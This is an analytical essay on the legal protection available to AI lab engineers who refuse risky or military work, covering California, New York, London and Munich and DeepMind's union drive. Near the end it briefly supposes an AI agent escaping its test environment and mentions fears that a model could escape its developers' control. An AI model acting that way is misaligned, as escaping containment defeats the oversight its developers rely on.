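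The company also writes the framework and can change it. If the engineer refuses on Monday because the framework requires 1,000 runs, her managers could reduce the number to 200 and ask her again on Tuesday. The task would no longer breach the framework, though it would be just as dangerous. But SB 53 requires the company to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, which some companies would rather avoid.

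SB 53 also gives way to federal law, and to the terms of a federal contract that strictly conflict with it, so an engineer on a Pentagon project could lose the law's protection. State AI laws may not last in their present form, because Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace the patchwork of state laws with federal legislation.

### One engineer in four cities

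Suppose a large AI company plans to release an agent on Friday that can log in to its customers' systems and act on them. On Monday a manager tells a research engineer to extend the agent's access to hospitals' ordering systems. She refuses because the company has tested the agent in only 200 runs, all of which went well. An agent that fails in 1.5% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 200 (0.985²⁰⁰), and at 10,000 orders a day it would produce about 150 bad orders a day. The safety team thinks the true failure rate is far lower.

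Two of the four grounds hardly help her. She and her co-workers are in no danger, so she cannot rely on laws such as the California provision described in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2025), which protects employees who refuse work that violates occupational safety standards. The conscience rules do not fit her objection either, because more testing would satisfy her. They would fit better if she thought it wrong to let any machine decide about patients.

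That leaves illegality and danger to the public. She should first check whether the hospitals have agreed to the new access. If they have not, the task may break computer crime laws in all four places, and she would not need to argue about the number of tests.

A researcher in San Francisco would rely on section 1102.5 and would have to show that the task would breach the framework or another law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) explains that the California Supreme Court settled the test for these claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). She has to show that her refusal contributed to the company's decision to punish her, and then the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. If she wins, she can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and her legal fees. If the task breaches nothing, she has very little to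 rely on. SB 53 might protect her for reporting the danger if she has a safety job and the danger is catastrophic, but not for refusing the task.

A researcher might persuade her team to refuse with her, since federal labor law protects some group action. But the action must be for "mutual aid or protection", and according to HR NEWS, the Supreme Court has held that this covers political advocacy only when it relates to employees' interests as employees. Engineers who refused out of concern for hospital patients would struggle to qualify unless they also objected to something about their own work, such as a schedule that left no time for testing. Workers whom Google fired or suspended over the Project Nimbus protests filed a complaint with the Labor Board in 2024, but according to HR NEWS no outcome has become public.

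An engineer in New York has the best legal position. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, in a broader version that took effect in 2022, protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that she reasonably believes breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Her belief about the law can be mistaken as long as it is reasonable, and if she refuses because of such a danger, she doesn't have to identify a law that the activity breaks.

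She would still have to show that the danger was specific. Her calculation and an example of how a wrong order could harm a patient would help. The company would answer that she had no evidence of any failure. Her case would be much weaker if the agent ordered office furniture, because a wrong order would not endanger anyone's health.

From January 2027 she could also use the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Combined with section 740, the Act gives her a stronger version of the California argument, because a reasonable belief that the task would breach the framework should be enough. The company might object that the RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue over violations. She could reply that she is suing over retaliation under the Labor Law, and that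 the RAISE Act preserves existing remedies.

In London she would rely on section 100 of the Employment Rights Act. Patients should count as "other persons", as the restaurant's customers did in the chef's case. She would argue that the danger to them was imminent because the release was four days away. A tribunal might accept that argument for hospital orders, but probably not if the release were six months away. Britain has no law requiring AI companies to follow their own frameworks, so breaching one would not by itself make the task unlawful.

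British law on whistleblowing is broader than section 100. It protects a worker who tells her employer something that she reasonably believes shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety and is in the public interest to disclose. The danger need not be imminent. She could also report a breach of a foreign law, such as SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. But the protection covers only what she reports, so the company could argue that it dismissed her only for disobeying an instruction.

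In Munich she can cite the AI Act as well as the company's own promises. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. If 200 runs are not enough to meet that duty, the company is infringing the Act, and German employees do not have to follow unlawful instructions. She could also argue that the instruction was unreasonable. Since 2017 the Federal Labor Court has held that employees need not follow an unreasonable instruction, even while a court is still considering it.

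A German employee who misjudges whether an instruction is binding generally bears the risk herself. If a court later decides that the instruction was lawful and reasonable, her refusal was a breach of contract. She would still be safer than an at-will employee, because German employers usually have to give a formal warning before they dismiss someone for misconduct. After the warning she could do the task under protest, or refuse again with a better idea of the possible consequences.

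| City | Best basis for refusing | What she has to prove | If she is reasonable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Section 1102.5, using the framework or another law | The task would result in a violation | The law probably protects her complaint but not her refusal |
| New York | Labor Law, section 740 | A reasonable belief in a violation, or in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The law still protects her refusal |
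| London | Employment Rights Act, section 100 | A reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger, and appropriate steps | The law still protects her refusal |
| Munich | The limits on an employer's instructions | The instruction was unlawful or unreasonable | She has breached her contract, but will probably get a warning first |

### Danger to the public that breaks no rule

Now suppose the hospitals have agreed to the access, the framework does not mention agents, and no regulator has set a minimum number of tests, but the engineer still thinks patients could die. In New York she could refuse under section 740. In London she could refuse if the danger was imminent, and in Munich she would have to persuade a court that a lawful instruction was unreasonable. In San Francisco, where many of the leading AI companies have offices, she would have no clear protection for refusing.

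This gap matters more in AI than in older kinds of engineering. An engineer who doubts a pressure vessel can usually find an official standard for its wall thickness. AI companies have few such standards for testing agents, and SB 53 leaves each large developer to write its own framework. A new danger is therefore likely to appear before any rule against it exists, which would leave an engineer in the same position as Grace Pierce.

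The proposed federal law would not close the gap either. It would protect an employee who told Congress about a substantial and specific danger that her company had not properly addressed, even if the company had broken no law, but it would not protect her if she refused work that added to the danger. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would cover her refusal only if she reasonably believed the work was unlawful.

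If an engineer's belief is reasonable enough to justify a letter to the attorney general, it is hard to see why it should not also justify declining the task. There is some reason to treat reports and refusals differently, because an official can check a report before acting on it, while a refusal takes effect at once and rests on the employee's own judgment. A company with a deadline could lose a good deal if many engineers refused harmless work, but in most cases it can ask somebody else.

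California could adopt New York's approach by extending SB 53's ban on retaliation to covered employees who refuse to take part in activities they have reasonable cause to believe pose the same danger. The change would be small because it would cover only safety staff and catastrophic risks. The engineer in the hospital example might still not be covered, since 150 bad orders a day could harm many patients without any single incident injuring more than 50.

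## Declining capability or deployment work at AI laboratories

An AI researcher would need legal protection less if her employer let her decline a task and do something else. Google has not promised this in its public statements. In October 2026 the BBC interviewed people who had just left Google DeepMind, or were about to, because of its military contracts. According to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*, a Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, has dedicated channels for employees to report concerns safely, and has strict policies to prevent retaliation.

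The spokesperson's reply is about reporting. If a manager asks an engineer to adapt a model for a military customer and she reports an objection, the policy should protect her from punishment for the report, but the spokesperson did not say whether she would still have to start the work. Microsoft's offer to help staff change teams had gaps, but it did address the work itself.

A rule that let staff decline tasks would normally be in a contract or staff handbook, and companies seldom publish those. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI has such a rule, and a sympathetic manager could reassign an objector without one. There is better evidence about DeepMind, because employees there have been asking for a right to refuse and so probably do not think they have one.

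### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's UK staff asked for union recognition in early May 2026, about a week after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind voted for the bid. Google pointed out that its staff in general had not voted. If, for example, 300 of 1,000 employees were members and all of them voted, 98% of members would be only 29% of the staff.

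The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, to restore its old pledge against weapons and surveillance work, and to set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google could grant that right and keep all its contracts, as long as enough of its staff were willing to do the work.

The workers' letter gave Google ten working days to recognize the Communication Workers Union and Unite or agree to mediated talks. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that on May 20 Google declined to recognize the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened a 20-working-day period for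 talks, which the two sides could extend. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the talks a "historic first."

The talks did not produce an agreement. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that resolves disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, according to a WIRED story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith from the outset.

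The unions applied at a good time, because Britain had just made recognition easier. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that since April 6, 2026, unions have not had to show that most workers are likely to support them. In a ballot they now need only a majority of the votes cast, whereas previously they also needed the support of 40% of the workers concerned. In a group of 1,200, the old rule would have required 480 votes in favor, but now 201 are enough if 400 people vote.

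Sources disagree about how many people the unions would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200 employees in London. The difference could matter to researchers, because a group of product staff might leave out people who work on new capabilities. Neither figure is necessarily final, because the Central Arbitration Committee has a process for settling which workers a union would represent. According to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), it first decides whether an application may proceed, then invites the two sides to agree on the group, and decides for them if they can't.

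The vote had not taken place by December 1, when Steinhorn wrote that staff would be voting soon. The organizers she interviewed hoped that more than half of the office would take part. The Committee has to complete the earlier stages before it can hold a ballot, so "soon" may be optimistic. (The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an older application by the same unions involving Google UK Limited, and does not show how this one will end.)

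Google has been more accommodating elsewhere in Britain. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that the company agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact staff who are not members. The agreement does not cover DeepMind, and Google said it signed to comply with the new employment law. Prospect can use this access to recruit, but Google still doesn't have to negotiate with the union.

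### Pay, hours and holidays

Even if the unions win the ballot, DeepMind's staff will not automatically get a right to refuse tasks. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which contains the recognition procedure, limits collective bargaining under that procedure to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to include other subjects. The limit looks like a compromise that makes an unwilling employer negotiate over pay and working time but leaves it in control of what the business does.

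DeepMind's management relies on this limit. According to Steinhorn, management argues that employees may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Management is right about what the law can compel, but it is free to discuss refusal voluntarily. The organizers want a right to refuse in the collective agreement, so they will have to persuade Google to accept one.

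The campaign's plans include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. A strike for a clause that lets staff decline tasks would arguably qualify, but a strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would be much harder to defend on those grounds. The right to decline tasks may therefore be a better strike demand than cancellation of the contract, even though most of the organizers probably care more about the contract.

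A right in the agreement would also need to be written as a term about individual employees. Collective agreements in Britain do not normally bind the employer and the union in court, but terms of this kind can become part of employees' contracts. An engineer with such a term in her contract could enforce it herself, and Google could not remove it by editing a web page, as it did with its pledge against weapons in 2025.

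Even a union confined to the three subjects could help objectors by winning a month of unpaid leave a year, which would let an engineer sit out a short deployment project without giving a reason. She would lose a month's pay, though, and her manager would not learn that anyone objected.

### What Liguori and Turner tried before they resigned

Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. She had no military assignment to refuse. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* gives her account of what she did next. She learned about Project Nimbus in 2024, when Google fired the employees who had protested against it. There was no internal movement in London then, so she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office. During maternity leave she considered not returning, but a departing colleague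 put her in touch with people organizing a union.

She stayed for another year to organize. In February 2026 she helped run a demonstration outside the office. In April, the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday to cover her absence, which she called a personal sick-out. She resigned in October, telling colleagues in a letter to "stay human." She later concluded that petitions had not been enough: "We should have gone on strike this year."

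The sick-out was the closest she came to refusing work, but it was more like the evasion of the chemist who calls in sick to avoid a test. Open refusal would have been awkward because she objected to what the company did with its technology, not to her own project. If she had refused to keep improving electrical grids because of the Pentagon deal, her manager could reasonably have asked how the two were related.

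Google disputes much of her case, including the premise that its technology is harming civilians. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, the company has previously said Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. Liguori also told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation", and Google responded by pointing to its reporting channels and its policies against retaliation. Both accounts may be accurate, since employees may still expect retaliation when company policy forbids it, particularly after the Nimbus firings.

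Steinhorn reports that her contract also barred researchers from making negative comments about DeepMind for life, and that the company is looking to amend such clauses retroactively after Liguori publicized hers. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reported in November that some employees were opposing clauses that could silence them even after they left. Such clauses also affect people who refuse tasks, because an engineer who loses her job after declining one cannot easily warn the person who takes it over.

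Alex Turner mostly tried to persuade other people to use their influence. In January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed Alex Pretti, he began looking into technology companies' links with the department. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how this grew into an attempt to stop the Pentagon deal. He asked many senior people to act, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and nearly all declined. By Turner's account, Russell agreed on stage at a conference to push his organization for a statement and promised a poll of its members, but neither appeared.

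Turner's best hope of stopping Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. He also co-signed a legal brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which put him at odds with Google's position. Turner wanted him to go further and threaten to leave. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, Turner recalls having lunch with Dean, who he thinks had enormous leverage.

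As a last attempt, Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, which led to the proposal that senior policy staff never answered. Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles." Turner replies that this cannot be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban on weapons from those principles. According to a news report carried by traeai, Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider defended the deal in April by saying that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That promise is narrower than the old one because it permits autonomous weapons with appropriate oversight.

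Turner warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of people and should weigh them accordingly. Dean's later departure from Google shows how hard it is to judge motives. He left in August 2026 to start a company with three colleagues, after Google's chief executive had tried over several meetings to keep them. Turner was glad that Dean had honored his pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connected the departure to the Pentagon.

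Turner thinks people who signed the 2018 pledge and stayed have three honest options: explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. A fourth is to stay, refuse any task connected to weapons, and say so. This would satisfy the promise not to "participate", but the promise not to "support" is harder to keep. An engineer who makes Gemini better at planning improves the product the Pentagon uses, whichever team she is on.

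### Objections to war and fears about AI

Biddle contrasts Liguori with the researchers who have quit because they fear that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori makes a similar contrast. According to HR NEWS, she believes that the danger lies in people choosing to use these systems without limits, and that attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility. A company can make both mistakes at once by using a model recklessly and training a more dangerous one.

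An employer's response should depend partly on whether an engineer objects to taking part in the work or to anyone doing it. Giving the task to a willing colleague can satisfy an engineer who doesn't want to help automate killing, but not one who thinks the next model could escape its developers' control.

Some objectors belong in both groups. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified settings, and also for developing superintelligence safely. He added that Google seems to have limited visibility of how the Pentagon uses its AI and no veto over that use. His military objection is partly factual, since a contract with a veto and regular audits would go some way toward resolving it, though such a contract would probably not resolve Liguori's.

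One response to engineers who object to military work is that their salaries allow them to refuse it. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, makes this point in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026), though he admires their position. He adds that it would be irresponsible not to push military AI as far as possible while adversaries do the same. Chell sells drones to armed forces, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he is probably right about the salaries. If so, a right to refuse would most help staff who can't afford to resign. His argument about adversaries, like Karp's about rifles, addresses what a country needs but not who has to build it.

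A commenter on Turner's essay suggests that a company could instead sign a government contract and deliberately carry it out badly. Another commenter replies that Google's deal rules out a veto and that nobody in charge seems inclined to obstruct it. Sabotage also raises a moral objection because it puts other people at risk without their knowledge. An engineer who secretly makes a targeting system less accurate might cause it to pick out the wrong building, whereas an open refusal lets the customer find someone competent.

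### Telling safety work from capability work

Many AI researchers who worry about dangerous models would like to do safety work and decline capability work, which makes models able to do more. The two are often hard to separate, which makes this arrangement difficult for a manager to accept. For example, researchers interested in safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. These researchers wanted a way to make AI systems do what people want, but the method also turned language models into much more useful products.

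An improvement can make each use of a system safer and still lead to more accidents. Suppose an AI agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of tasks, and a safety researcher halves the rate to 1%. Customers trust it more, so they give it 40,000 tasks a month instead of 10,000, and harmful mistakes rise from 200 to 400 a month. The researcher's contribution was not purely safety work, though it may still have done good, because the agent also completes many more useful tasks.

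Capability work and safety work can overlap. An engineer who speeds up training may let the company test a model more often for the same money, and a safety test of how well a model finds software flaws also shows its developers what it can do. An engineer who declines everything that might advance capabilities would have to decline most of the work at a laboratory, including much of what its safety teams do.

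Some tasks are more open to objection than others. Building a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons is very different from planning a training run ten times as large as the last one. Other tasks fall between these two, so an engineer has reason to name the task she objects to and the harm she expects, instead of just naming the department. Her manager can then see whether he could change the task to meet her objection.

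| Task | What the refuser fears | What might resolve it | Would a colleague doing it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model to choose military targets | Taking part in wrongful killing | For a pacifist, nothing | Yes, if she only wants to avoid taking part |
| Giving an agent access to customers' systems | Harmful mistakes | More tests or narrower permissions | No |
| Starting a much larger training run | Skills that the company can't control | Safeguards the company tests first, or a delay | No |
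| Improving a general-purpose model | Whatever its users might do with it | Limits on who may use it and how | Only if she objects to taking part |

Objections to deployment are usually easier to settle than objections to training. In the hospital example, the engineer could agree to extend the agent's access after another 800 test runs, or to let it draft orders that a pharmacist approves. Her manager would know what she wanted and how long it would take. An engineer who refuses to help with a training run may have to argue about what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do.

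A company can withdraw a deployed agent's access if it misbehaves, though it can't undo the harm already done. If the company trains a model with a dangerous skill, it has to keep that model from being stolen or misused for as long as it exists. An objection to training may therefore prevent more harm than an objection to deployment, though it is harder to prove. Someone who refuses training work can strengthen her case by naming a condition, such as completing a test of the company's security before the run begins. Her manager can meet such a condition, but he can't do much about a general fear of progress.

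The fourth row of the table is the hardest case for a refusal policy. A few of DeepMind's engineers could move from Gemini to projects in biology or weather forecasting. But if 300 people objected to improving Gemini because the Pentagon uses it, the company would probably not have 300 other suitable jobs, and their objection would amount to a demand that it change its main business. A clause in a union agreement would need to say whether a "project" means a particular military contract or the underlying model. The narrower meaning would have protected very few people at Google in the past year, perhaps because few have been assigned to work directly on a military contract. The broader meaning would give Google a strong reason not to sign the agreement.

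### Whether refusers leave less careful colleagues in charge

The strongest argument for an anxious researcher to keep doing capability work is that somebody less anxious would replace her. Suppose ten engineers independently review a model with a serious flaw before its release. Three of them are worried about AI and each has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw, while the other seven each have a 10% chance. The chance that at least one person notices is about 84%. If the three resign and reviewers like the other seven replace them, it falls to about 65%, so the team misses the flaw more than twice as often.

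Like Greene's argument about influence, this counts against resigning more than against refusing a task, because an engineer who stays can still review the model. She may know it less well because she did not help build it, but she might notice things that its builders, keen to finish, overlook.

It also assumes that worried people say what they have noticed. Mousicos's report of AI workers who keep quiet in meetings suggests that many don't. If the three engineers stay and say nothing, the team depends on the other seven, who have about a 52% chance of noticing the flaw. The company would have been better off with three ordinary reviewers in their place who spoke up. A researcher who stays in capability work to be a moderating influence should therefore consider how recently she has had that effect.

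One researcher's refusal to work on a model would slow the project only slightly. Suppose 20 researchers contribute equally to a 200-day project, one of them refuses, and her replacement is 80% as productive. The team loses 1% of its output and finishes about two days later. If she spends the 200 days testing the model with a safety team of four, that team grows by a quarter. The extra testing is probably worth far more than the delay, so an objector who thinks a model is dangerous should ask for testing work in particular, not just for a transfer.

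Competition between laboratories also complicates the effect of refusing. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that several of Google's top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competing laboratories, while the company's next large model was months behind schedule. The article doesn't show that the departures caused the delay. A researcher who refuses capability work at one company and then does it at another helps the second company at the first one's expense and does very little to slow the technology. If she leaves the field, she adds to the shortage of people who can do the work, though others will want her job.

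Opinions differ on how much a laboratory needs each researcher. DeepMind's organizers, who have a reason to sound confident before a ballot, told Steinhorn that their skills are scarce, that the human resources team worries about losing people, and that the company has not had layoffs in years. Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. Both accounts could be true, because a laboratory may struggle to replace researchers and still be unwilling to change its strategy to please them, as when Google let Dean leave although he was as hard to replace as anyone.

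Liguori thinks the answer is to act together. She asked Steinhorn to imagine a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, systems that need constant attention, though she did not claim that one was close. A joint refusal would address the problem of competitors, since a laboratory has less reason to hurry if its rivals have also stopped. It would have to include most of the leading laboratories, and a company that kept going could gain months on the rest. The earlier calculations also apply, because AI agents can do more of the maintenance every year. DeepMind's organizers gave Steinhorn this as a reason to unionize now.

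A safety pause by the company would make an individual refusal easier to defend. Suppose a laboratory stops training for ten days because an agent has escaped its test environment, and an engineer had declined to work on the same run a week earlier. The pause shows that the company could tolerate a ten-day delay, which managers tend to deny when an employee asks for one. It does not prove that her forecast was right, since she may have been worried about something else. Afterward she should ask what has changed. She should return to the work if the company has fixed the test environment and that was her objection, but she has as much reason to refuse as before if it has only waited.
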